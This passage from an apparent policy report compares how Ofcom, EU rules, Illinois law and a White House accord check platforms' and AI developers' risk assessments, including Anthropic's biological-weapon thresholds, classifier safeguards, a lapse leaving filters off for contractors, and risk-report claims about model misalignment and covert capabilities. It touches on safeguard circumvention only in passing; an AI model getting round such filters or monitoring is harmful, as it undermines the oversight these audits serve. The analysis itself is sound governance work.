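The foundation compared these ratings with two pieces of research. In its own study, over 95% of the posts that Instagram and TikTok recommended to a 15-year-old's account contained harmful suicide, self-harm or intense depression content. This is alarming evidence of what the recommender systems can show one user, but it does not show how many teenagers have such a feed. The other piece of research found that more than a third of 13- to 17-year-olds had encountered suicide, self-harm, depression or eating disorder content on six of the largest sites in the previous week, which is more useful for judging a risk rating. A low rating may have been correct for some of the services behind the 34 assessments, but for the biggest social networks it is hard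 to reconcile with that much exposure.

Ofcom had itself pointed out that no service claimed a high risk, so its disagreement with the foundation is mostly about what it should have done next. The foundation argues that Ofcom "tacitly endorsed" the other platforms' ratings by asking only five to reconsider theirs, and that companies infer from private discussions that the regulator is reluctant to act. "Endorsed" is too strong, since Ofcom declined to approve even Snapchat's corrected assessment. But if Ofcom doesn't object, a company can keep its low rating and the lighter measures that come with it.

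Ofcom promised companies individual feedback and said it would take enforcement action if they did not improve. In response to wider criticism that it is too slow, it told the House of Lords in written evidence that it must consult on its policies, base decisions on robust evidence, respect human rights law and let firms respond. Smith (2026) quotes this evidence in *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?* and considers such delays typical of laws that leave the detailed rules to a regulator.

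That explains why writing codes takes years, but it is a weaker reason for not challenging doubtful ratings. Ofcom challenged Snapchat's rating without a public consultation or formal investigation, and it could have put the same question to every large platform that rated its self-harm risk low. Sir Jeremy Wright, a former minister who helped design the law, made a broader complaint to the Communications and Digital Committee's *The Online Safety Act* (2026) inquiry, saying that the Act "allows for more action than the regulator is prepared to take".

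### The second year

On 1 April 2026 Ofcom sent legally binding requests to 30 providers, covering 43 services and more than 70 risk assessments. The providers had until 31 July to reply. The sample was smaller than in the first year and concentrated on what Ofcom called the largest and riskiest sites and apps.

The Act will also require services that Ofcom lists as "categorised" to publish summaries of their risk assessments. In April, Ofcom expected the list to cover some of the most popular social networks and search engines. Ofcom's *Online Safety industry bulletin* (2026), issued in June, scheduled the list for July, together with a consultation on the services' additional duties. The summaries would at least let outsiders see which platforms still call themselves low-risk, though how well outsiders could understand the reasons would depend on how much evidence the companies must include.

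Since the July deadline, Ofcom has opened its first investigation into Meta under the Act. It concerns Instants, an Instagram feature for photos that disappear once viewed, which Meta launched in May 2026. Some users posted pictures by accident because they had not realised that the app sends a photo as soon as they take it. Ofcom is investigating whether Meta made a suitable and sufficient assessment of the risks from illegal content and the risks to children before the launch, and has not found a breach. Meta says that it is cooperating and that the feature has built-in safety controls, according to The News International's *UK regulator probes Meta over child safety risks in Instagram's 'Instants' feature* (2026).

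The case resembles the EU's action over TikTok Lite, but Ofcom took about five months to start, while the Commission opened proceedings within weeks of the launch. In September 2025, the Molly Rose Foundation had asked for an investigation into Meta's risk assessments over a different matter. It argued in its letter that a sufficient assessment would have caught policies that Meta had since admitted were a mistake (Molly Rose Foundation, 2025).

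Ofcom may hear about future launches sooner. In May 2026 the companies behind Facebook, Instagram, Roblox, Snapchat and YouTube agreed to notify it whenever they update a risk assessment before a significant change. TikTok said it would do so "where required". The promise goes beyond the Act, so Ofcom would have no direct legal remedy if a company broke it.

There is little sign yet that the assessments have made children safer. Ofcom's research found that 73% of 11- to 17-year-olds encountered harmful content within a four-week period, a share that has changed little since the children's duties took effect in July 2025. In October 2026 Ofcom again reported no significant change (William, 2026, *Online safety laws has so far not helped protect children in UK*). Wright told the Lords that the flat figures may hide some success if the number of online harms is growing. That is possible, but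 the surveys cannot confirm it or separate the effect of better risk assessments from the effects of everything else companies did.

### Would this work for AI developers?

A regulator that reads many companies' assessments can notice things that an auditor of a single company would not. If nine out of ten apps that let adults message children rate the grooming risk as high, the tenth has to explain what it does differently. An AI regulator could compare developers in the same way. If most developers gave a model further training before testing whether it could help make a pathogen, and one developer used only simple prompts, the regulator would know to question that developer's low rating first.

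But comparing companies' risk assessments exposes mistakes only if the companies make different ones. No platform rated itself high-risk for self-harm content, so none stood out. The ratings looked wrong because surveys and test accounts had measured what teenagers were actually seeing. For the most serious AI risks there are no victims to survey, so a regulator would need model evaluations, either its own or from a body such as the UK AI Security Institute, to find out whether the whole industry had underestimated those risks.

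There are also far fewer companies to compare. The White House announcement of December 2026 named only six that would hire external safety auditors. Six records are too few to determine a normal risk rating, but a small team could read them all closely and compare the methods instead of the scores. The regulator could then share good methods without naming the companies that used them, as Ofcom's review did for platforms, although it would be harder to keep the companies anonymous with so few.

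Staffing is a serious constraint. Ofcom has about 450 people working on online safety, and its chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, told the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee that it needs more resources (*The work of Ofcom*, 2026). He said two Ofcom lawyers faced 50 from Meta, TikTok and X in the court case over data. An AI regulator overseeing six companies would need fewer people, but it would have to compete with the developers to hire specialists in biology, hacking and machine learning.

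Cheshire also described how Ofcom learned about Grok, the chatbot that X users had asked to undress people in photographs. He said Ofcom did not know what Grok had done until it investigated, and that "it just appeared". Weeks earlier, Ofcom had said it would monitor whether companies assess the risks before adding generative AI features. A yearly request for documents is badly suited to a product whose behaviour can change with an update. Advance notice of the kind the platforms promised in May would be better suited to AI developers, provided the law required it and the regulator had time to test the model before release.

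Generative AI will also make risk assessments easier to produce. According to the Molly Rose Foundation, Ofcom said it was relaxed about Meta using generative AI to write its risk assessments as long as they met the legal standard. That is reasonable if the reviewer checks the evidence, but if the reviewer mainly checks that every heading is filled in, an AI developer's own model could write a passing assessment in minutes.

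The skilled-person audit could make up for some of this. A regulator that doubted the rating of a safeguard in a developer's assessment could order an expert to test only that safeguard, without paying for a full audit of every company every year. But the regulator would first have to suspect the right company, which yearly audits of every company don't require. In an industry with six companies, auditing only some of them would also save little money.

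## How AI developers assess their own models

AI developers also review their own risks, but the leading ones do so under a policy they published beforehand, called a safety framework. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve frameworks. METR is a research organisation that tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities.

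### From a dangerous capability to a release

Most frameworks describe a similar procedure:

1. The company names a dangerous capability, after working out how a model could contribute to a disaster. The most common ones are helping to make biological weapons, helping with cyberattacks and automating AI research.
2. It sets a threshold, which describes how much of that capability would call for stronger protection.
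3. It tests the model, trying to bring out the most it can do.
4. It compares the results with the threshold.
5. If the model has reached the threshold, or may have, the company applies the safeguards for that level. Some limit what users can get from the model, and others protect the model against theft.
6. It decides whether to release the model, and to whom.
7. It publishes its findings, usually in a system card, a long document about one model that comes out when the model does.

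Comparing the results with the threshold takes the most judgement, because no test directly measures whether a model would help someone cause a massacre. A company can take precautions under this uncertainty. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not established that the model could help people with basic scientific training make a weapon, but it switched on stronger protections because it could no longer confidently rule this out. Ofcom asks platforms for similar caution when their evidence is inconclusive.

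A developer can limit a model's release to selected users. In April 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos Preview was too large a jump in capability for general release, and gave it only to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

### How Anthropic assessed Mythos 5 for biological weapons

Anthropic released the next model in that line, Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. The thresholds for its assessment came from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's safety framework. Anthropic's reports call the two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons CB-1 and CB-2:

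- A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage, and to use it.
- A model reaches CB-2 if a well-resourced team could use it to develop and deploy a new weapon, one that could do as much harm as COVID-19 or more, without recruiting one of the few hundred leading specialists whom it would otherwise need.

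Anthropic already treats several of its models as having CB-1 capabilities. Its newer tests therefore focus on whether a model can replace expert researchers or meaningfully speed up their work, according to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside review of the assessment of the next version. People run some of these tests. Others are automated, including one in which the model designs RNA sequences.

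In the system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached CB-1 but judged that it had not reached CB-2, which it called "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that the model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The CB-2 judgment therefore depended on whether the model could replace an expert the attackers lacked or only help them significantly, and that difference is hard to measure.

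Anthropic had also revised the CB-2 threshold on 26 May, two weeks before the release. Anthropic (2026) says the new wording better matches the threat that concerns the company. The timing does not prove that the company changed the threshold to suit the model, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on the change. But outsiders cannot tell from the verdict alone whether Mythos 5 would also have stayed below the old threshold.

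Reaching the CB-2 threshold would have had a limited effect. At that level, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more uses of the model, identify the most worrying routes to a weapon and advise policymakers on detecting them. The framework also contains a stricter standard, under which a developer should argue convincingly that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to get help that could lead to catastrophe. Anthropic recommends this standard for the whole industry but says it cannot commit to following it alone.

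CB-1 requires protections that Anthropic calls ASL-3. They include classifiers (AI filters that block dangerous exchanges), exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who report ways around the filters, and security against theft of the model. With these in place, Anthropic released the same model in two versions. It released Fable 5 to the general public. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that a weaker model answers questions on some sensitive topics in Fable 5's place. Anthropic lifted the safeguards in some areas for Mythos 5 and released it to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers.

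Anthropic had deliberately set Fable's safeguards to catch some harmless requests. In August it cut the biology blocks by about 85% to reduce these false alarms, while still blocking work such as virology and toxicology that can serve both medicine and weapons (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). The June system card therefore no longer described the product people were using. The framework allows such changes if the company tracks and reports the noteworthy ones, generally in its next Risk Report.

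Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all of its public models and some internal ones. In each report, the company must estimate the risk that remains after its safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. X calculated its residual risk by multiplying scores, whereas Anthropic argues for its ratings in prose. The August report's argument about misalignment, the danger that a model pursues harmful goals of its own, rests on eight claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. A reader who disputes a claim can see which part of the conclusion depends on it.

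The August report also disclosed that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons had not run on its contractors' chats with its models from May 2025 until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Tests of the filters themselves would not have revealed this serious failure, because the company had failed to switch them on for the contractors.

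In September Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 the same classification, CB-1 but not CB-2, again with some uncertainty. In November it kept the two-version arrangement for version 5.2, and organisations doing beneficial biomedical or cybersecurity work can apply for the less restricted model (Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026)).

### Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind compared

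OpenAI's framework is called the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is called the Frontier Safety Framework. All three companies have a threshold for biological weapons, but they define it differently.

| | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with weapons | CB-1: significant help to people with basic technical training | High: meaningful help to novices in making known threats | Help to actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm "at severe scale" |
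| More advanced danger | CB-2: replacing rare experts in developing new weapons | Critical: helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completing the engineering of a biological threat without human intervention | Covered by the same threshold if it adds enough expected harm |
| Point of comparison | For CB-2, a world with only the best AI models of 2023 | Tools available in 2021 | A world without generative AI |
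| Final decision | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Management, advised by an internal safety group | No clearly identified body that can stop a release independently |

A threshold is defined by how much a model adds to what people could do without it, so the choice of baseline matters. If a company compared each new model with the previous year's, every increase might look small even as the total danger grew. A fixed baseline prevents this, but the three companies chose different ones, so "below the threshold" at one company may not mean the same at another.

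Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the High threshold needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release, while one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, objects that OpenAI had not yet worked out how it would respond to Critical capabilities.

At all three companies, executives have a large say in model releases. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of the framework) approve the Risk Report and any resulting release plans. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors. The report needs approval from the board and the trust only if the decision relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models make the danger unavoidable.

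OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group of internal leaders that reviews whether safeguards are sufficient, but management makes the final decision, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card from a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, urges OpenAI to end leadership's power to override the group. The index also says it is unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement.

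The companies can also rewrite their frameworks. Anthropic issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The company must publish a new version by the day it takes effect and list the changes, but does not have to give advance notice.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy made the largest change. Anthropic had previously promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. It now separates what it will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It argues that if one careful company stopped, the least careful ones would set the pace and the world might be less safe. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the Anthropic employee who led the rewrite takes significant responsibility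 for it and says some old requirements had distorted the company's safety work.

Anthropic still promises to delay in some situations, for example if it has a clear lead with a model that could automate AI research and cannot yet make a strong case that the catastrophic risk is contained. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping their pledges to pause unilaterally, which the reviewers called a "moving goalpost".

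Anthropic's reasoning about competitors is coherent, since a pause by one company might do little to reduce the total risk. But the old promise was much easier to check. An outsider needed to know whether the safeguards existed when the company released a model. Checking the new promise also requires knowing how far ahead Anthropic is and what its competitors are about to release.

In its 2025 rewrite of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a category of danger because it did not fit the company's definition of severe harm. TheZvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this argument weak and noted that the first version had a Critical threshold for models that could convince almost anyone to act. The EU's code of practice later made harmful manipulation one of its four mandatory risks, and Google DeepMind's framework also covers it.

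### What outside graders found

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. The researchers, from SaferAI, adapted these criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria cover four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance, which concerns who makes and checks the decisions. The researchers gave reasons and quotations for each of the 780 scores so that readers could check them.

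Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the Canadian company Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers calculated that a company would score 54% if it adopted the best practice among the twelve companies on every criterion. AI companies have less reason to object to this standard than to a comparison with aviation, which learned from decades of accidents, because their competitors have already put these practices in their frameworks.

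The gap between the median score and the score from combining the best practices was widest in governance, at 20% against 75%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal audit. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero, although Anthropic scored 75%. Most frameworks had almost nothing on finding dangers the company had not already considered, and every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. Many companies used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without explaining how to measure them.

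The scores depend on SaferAI's idea of good risk management. The criteria build on an earlier proposal led by Siméon Campos, who also worked on the scoring study. The researchers scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. Anthropic has rewritten its framework since then, so its score of 34% does not apply to the current version.

The AI Safety Index covers more than the frameworks. For the Summer 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using mostly public evidence available up to 3 June. Five companies also answered a survey. The experts chose their own weights, and the institute averaged their grades.

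| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | C- |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | F | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D- | D- |
| xAI | F | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F |

Both exercises ranked Anthropic first but found that even it fell well short of the standard. The ranking is probably more reliable than the exact grades. The institute keeps each expert's grades confidential, so readers cannot see how much the experts disagreed. A company that publishes more also gives graders more to reward.

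Neither group could check whether the companies kept the commitments in their documents. Anthropic could earn credit for a framework that required filters while the filters were off for contractors, and the public learned they were off only when Anthropic disclosed it. Graders also cannot see what a company has redacted or which objections employees raised before a release.

A reviewer with more access can also test a report's reasoning. METR (2026) used non-public material to review part of Anthropic's February Risk Report, which argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim and had significant problems with analytical rigour. Its objection shows that a detailed public report can contain a weak argument, though it does not prove that the risk was high.

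### The proposal for internal audit

An internal audit unit could help with problems that graders of public documents cannot see. It checks a company's risk management and reports directly to the board, so that the managers it checks do not control what the board hears. Banks and listed companies commonly have one. Because the unit belongs to the company or works for it, its checks cannot replace an outside audit.

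Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, describe three levels at which such a unit could work:

- At the level of the model, it would check whether the tests for dangerous capabilities measure what they should and whether the model's filters work. This gives the most direct evidence, but it needs scarce experts, can delay releases and goes out of date quickly as people find new ways around the filters.
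- At the level of the surrounding systems, it would check access controls, monitoring, incident response and protection against theft. These change more slowly, and auditors with ordinary IT and security skills can do much of the work.
- At the level of governance, it would check who can approve or stop a release and whether warnings reach the board. This is the cheapest kind of audit and stays valid longest, but it says little about what a model can do.

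The contractor chats show why the middle level matters. Testing only the filters could have shown that they worked well, but an auditor of the surrounding systems would have asked for a list of every route into the models and checked that the filters ran on each one.

Gomez and colleagues favour a mixed team, in which a chief audit executive inside the company works with outside specialists. The executive could see the most sensitive material, while the specialists would see only what they needed, perhaps in a secure room or for a limited time. The researchers also recommend auditing different subjects on different schedules. They cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so an annual audit of models would miss most releases. Decision-making rules change more slowly and could be audited less often.

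This is a proposal, and the researchers do not report trying it at an AI company. Its main weakness is that the internal auditor may lack independence. In a company run by its founders, the auditor may find it hard to oppose a release the founders want, even when reporting directly to the board. The public would learn nothing from the audits unless the company published the results.

Anthropic already has some of the parts of an internal audit unit. At least 200 employees can read the unredacted Risk Reports, staff can report possible violations anonymously, and the board receives quarterly updates on those reports. Anthropic also commits to regular internal reviews of how it carries out its framework, but the framework does not specify who conducts them or whether the results go to the board. An internal audit unit would need designated reviewers and a requirement to report their results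 to the board.

### How these assessments differ from platforms'

The frameworks cover far fewer dangers than the platforms' assessments do. A designated platform has to consider risks as varied as unsafe chargers and harm to elections, while an AI developer can concentrate on a few possible catastrophes and test for each one in depth. But a narrow framework can miss harm that is already happening. The Future of Life Institute notes a growing number of lawsuits alleging that chatbots encouraged users' self-harm before their suicides, and neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's thresholds cover such harm. Anthropic says its framework is only one part of its safety work and that other policies deal with other harms.

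An explicit threshold makes a company's judgement more consequential. When X rated its residual risk from child abuse material as low, this only lowered the priority of further work on it. By contrast, Anthropic must maintain a specified list of protections when it treats a model as having reached CB-1, and an auditor could check each one. The wording of the threshold still leaves room for argument, but it is clear what the company must do once it treats a model as having reached it.

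Developers also do much of their testing before release, which TikTok failed to do with the TikTok Lite rewards programme. Testing just before release can still be too late for some dangers, because companies use their models internally first. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use before a model is widely used within the company.

Platforms have much more evidence about actual harm than AI developers do. In September 2026, Anthropic said that no company had yet publicly shared evidence of possible misuse of its products to develop biological weapons, according to *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models misused to develop biological weapons* (Zimmermann, 2026). Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) began to fill that gap with case studies of operations the company had disrupted since December 2025, including biological misuse.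 Such cases can show which safeguards people try to get around, but like X's enforcement figures, they cover only the misuse that the company caught.

The most important difference is that developers can change their own rules, while a platform such as Temu, which was fined under the DSA, cannot change that law. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had fallen slightly short of its first framework. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques. The company judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, and its new framework extended the interval between tests from three months to six.

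Developers need some freedom to revise their thresholds, because a threshold written before anyone understood a danger may turn out to be wrong. Anthropic, for example, decided that its original threshold for models that could copy themselves and operate independently did not justify the stronger safeguards attached to it. A developer that changes a threshold shortly before a release could let outsiders judge the change by publishing the model's result under both the old wording and the new.

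## Who must submit to an outside audit

Every platform designated under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) must pay an independent auditor to check it at least once a year. No AI developer has yet gone through a compulsory audit of its safety work. Illinois will require one from 2028. OpenAI's first audit under the DSA will cover ChatGPT from January 2027.

### The yearly audit of platforms

Article 37 of the DSA requires outside audits. The European Commission added detailed rules in October 2023 through Delegated Regulation 2024/436.

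Article 37 applies to companies because of their size. Companies report their own user counts, and the Commission publishes them without endorsing how they were calculated (PPC Land, *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*, 2026). The gaming service Roblox came under the rules in August 2026 with 46.6 million declared users, 1.6 million above the threshold of 45 million. The Commission must end a service's designation if the service stays below the threshold for a full year, and it did so for the adult streaming site Stripchat in May 2025.

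The audit covers much more than the risk assessment. According to Article 37 in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, the auditor checks whether the platform complies with all its duties under Chapter III of the DSA. These include explaining how recommender systems work, labelling advertisements, protecting minors and giving researchers access to data. The auditor also checks any commitments the platform has made under codes of conduct and crisis protocols. A platform can refuse to sign a code of conduct, but once it signs, an auditor checks every year whether it has complied.

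Some of these duties are easy to check, such as whether a company published a report on time. The risk assessment is harder, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) lists what the auditor has to analyse:

- how the company identified each risk, including differences between countries and languages;
- how it estimated probability and severity, and whether its estimates were appropriate;
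- whether it tested its assumptions with the groups most affected;
- whether it correctly picked out the new features that needed an assessment before launch.

The auditor must judge whether the safeguards are reasonable, proportionate and effective, partly by comparing how the company dealt with the risk before and after introducing them. An auditor who fully followed these rules could not perform a checkbox audit. In TikTok Lite's case, for example, the auditor would have had to decide whether a rewards programme needed its own assessment, rather than only confirm that TikTok had a procedure for deciding this.

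Before any checks begin, the company must describe its internal controls to the auditor and hand over the benchmarks and measurements it uses to monitor its own compliance. It must then give the auditor access to all necessary data, including personal data, and to its computer systems, testing environments, staff and premises. The auditor must also have access to subcontractors, such as a firm that employs the platform's moderators. The company may not influence which methods or tests the auditor chooses.

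The auditor must reach a "reasonable level of assurance", which the regulation defines as high but not absolute. The auditor needs enough good evidence to state whether the company complied with each duty.

Each audit period starts when the last one ends, so there are no gaps between audits. A newly designated service's first audit period begins four months after the Commission notifies it, and the auditor must finish the report within a year of that date. If the result is not fully positive, the company has one month to set out how it will follow the recommendations or to justify not following them. The company must publish the audit report three months after the audit is complete, according to the official summary on EUR-Lex, but it can leave out confidential information.

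Together, these periods allow up to 19 months between notification and publication. The first group of platforms took the full 19 months, from April 2023 to the end of November 2024. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) counts 19 companies that published in that round.

### Outside tests under the EU's AI rules

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Unlike Article 37 of the Digital Services Act, it does not require a yearly audit of whether developers have met their obligations.

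The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to requiring outside audits. A company that signs its safety chapter commits to having qualified, independent evaluators assess its models for systemic risks, in addition to its own tests. It can skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if it searched early and could not find suitable evaluators, in which case it must take the extra uncertainty into account. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, but Meta refused and has to show in other ways that it complies with the AI Act.

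These outsiders test a model but do not check whether the company followed its safety framework, who approved the release or whether its filters were running. They could therefore easily have missed the gap in Anthropic's filters for contractors.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model, including its source code. It can use these powers when a company's documents are not enough to determine whether it complied, or to investigate a systemic risk. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

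Like Ofcom's power to order a skilled-person audit, this power does not guarantee that anyone outside will look at every company every year.

### One US state requires audits, and two are preparing for them

Illinois law requires a frontier AI developer to have an outside audit. The Transparency Coalition credits Illinois, California and Virginia with laying the foundation for such audits, but California and Virginia do not require them.

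Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which became law in July 2026, requires a yearly independent audit of frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the preceding year. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe the Act as the third state law to impose safety and reporting duties on large AI developers, after those of California and New York, and the first to require such an audit. Most of the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement takes effect a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

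The auditor's main task is to verify that the developer complies with its own safety framework, according to FMG Law's *Illinois legislature passes landmark AI safety bill*. The Illinois General Assembly's text of the Act defines such a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". Under the Act, the framework must address cybersecurity, internal governance, third-party evaluations and risks from models a company uses internally, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Separate provisions cover the auditor's access and how the results are reported, kept and published.

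Like the DSA's treatment of codes of conduct, the Illinois law has an outsider check whether a company keeps its own promises. This matters a great deal for AI developers because so many of their safety rules are promises. An auditor could check whether Anthropic completed its tests on time and ran its filters everywhere its framework requires them. But a developer with a vague framework would have less to fear from the audit than one with a precise framework.

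The penalties are small. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act, and the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The smallest company that the audit duty could cover has $500 million in annual revenue, and $1 million is 0.2% of that. A DSA fine on the same revenue could be $30 million.

California has two new laws on AI auditors, but neither requires developers to hire one. Under SB 813, a state agency is to bring together working groups to develop standards and procedures for "independent verification organizations", the law's name for AI auditors. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. California's earlier frontier AI law, SB 53, requires developers to publish safety information and lets government bodies verify it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues,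 2026) calls this a way of producing evidence for later policy.

Virginia's HB 797 orders a legislative commission to study how the state could license AI auditors and to recommend a bill, which legislators could take up in early 2027.

Illinois creates demand for audits but depends on there being competent firms to do them, while California is organising such firms without guaranteeing them any work. The two approaches could complement each other because OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in California, and an auditor inspecting their offices for the Illinois law might need to be on California's register.

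### The federal bill and the White House accord

A bipartisan bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would require the largest AI companies to submit their language models to independent audits. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, endorsed that requirement in September 2026. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that the company had supported state AI laws before but had never backed a federal audit mandate.

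OpenAI's endorsement weakens the argument that compulsory audits are unworkable, because a company that would face them is willing to have them. But OpenAI backed parts of the bill, which doesn't mean it would accept any kind of audit. How demanding the duty is will depend on details such as what the auditor can access and what happens after a bad result.

The White House has meanwhile obtained promises from companies without a new law. In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed an accord that contained four commitments but no deadlines. On 3 December the White House published deadlines it had agreed with the companies. By 31 December each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a plan for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and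 aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

Stan notes that the commitments are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract. The auditors are also due a month before the minimum standards for the controls have to exist, which is an awkward order. Still, the accord would put auditors in contact with six companies a year before the Illinois duty begins, and the companies could use that year to learn what an auditor needs to see.

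### How the duties compare

Four of these arrangements already commit companies to some form of outside check:

| | DSA | EU AI Act and code of practice | Illinois law | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Designation, based on 45 million monthly EU users | A general-purpose model with systemic risk; regular outside tests only for signatories of the code | A frontier developer with over $500 million in revenue the year before | Signing, which six companies have done |
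| **Scope** | All duties in Chapter III, plus codes the company has signed | Systemic risks of the model | Compliance with the developer's safety framework | Not defined in the dated commitments |
| **Auditor** | One or more independent organisations hired by the company | Outside evaluators chosen by the company, or experts appointed by the Commission | Independent third party hired by the company | External auditor hired by the company |
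| **Access** | Data, systems, staff, premises and subcontractors | What the tests need; the Commission can demand the source code | Under provisions in the Act | Not covered by the dated commitments |
| **Publication** | Audit report without confidential parts, three months after completion | Report on the model goes to the Commission; the public gets a summary where needed | Under provisions in the Act | Not covered by the dated commitments |
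| **Maximum penalty** | 6% of worldwide turnover | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million, then $3 million | None |
| **Start** | 2023 | Enforcement since August 2026 | January 2028 for audits | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026 |

The triggers leave out different companies. A start-up with $100 million in revenue and a model that could help make a pathogen would not need an audit under the Illinois law, or under the DSA if it had few European users. The AI Act's test suits that danger better because it depends on what the model can do. Developers of the largest models can also tell in advance that they are covered, because Article 51 presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations) has high-impact capabilities. For a model trained with less, someone still has to assess its capabilities or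 impact.

### ChatGPT becomes a very large search engine

ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot that the Commission has designated under the DSA. OpenAI disclosed in October 2025 that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU, well over twice the threshold. Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a ‘Very Large Online Platform’* (2026) reported that the Commission aimed to finish the procedure in the first quarter of 2026, but the decision came on 31 August. By then the declared figure was 159.1 million, an average for the six months to March 2026, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (2026).

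Part of the difficulty was deciding whether ChatGPT met the DSA's definition of a search engine. Under that definition, a search engine must in principle be able to search the whole web for an answer to any query, but it may present the results "in any format". ChatGPT writes an answer where Google returns links, but Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argued in *Between search and platform* that the format makes no difference if the service finds information across the web and delivers it to the user. They pointed to the preamble of the AI Act, which says that a chatbot may serve as a search engine when it searches the web and works the results into its answer. The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026) similarly calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine. When Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026)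 appeared in February, no court had yet applied the definition to generative AI.

#### What OpenAI must do, and when

The extra duties begin four months after notification, in January 2027 according to the Commission. OpenAI must finish its first risk assessment by then and repeat it at least once a year. It must also publish a searchable record of the advertisements on ChatGPT and let vetted researchers request data.

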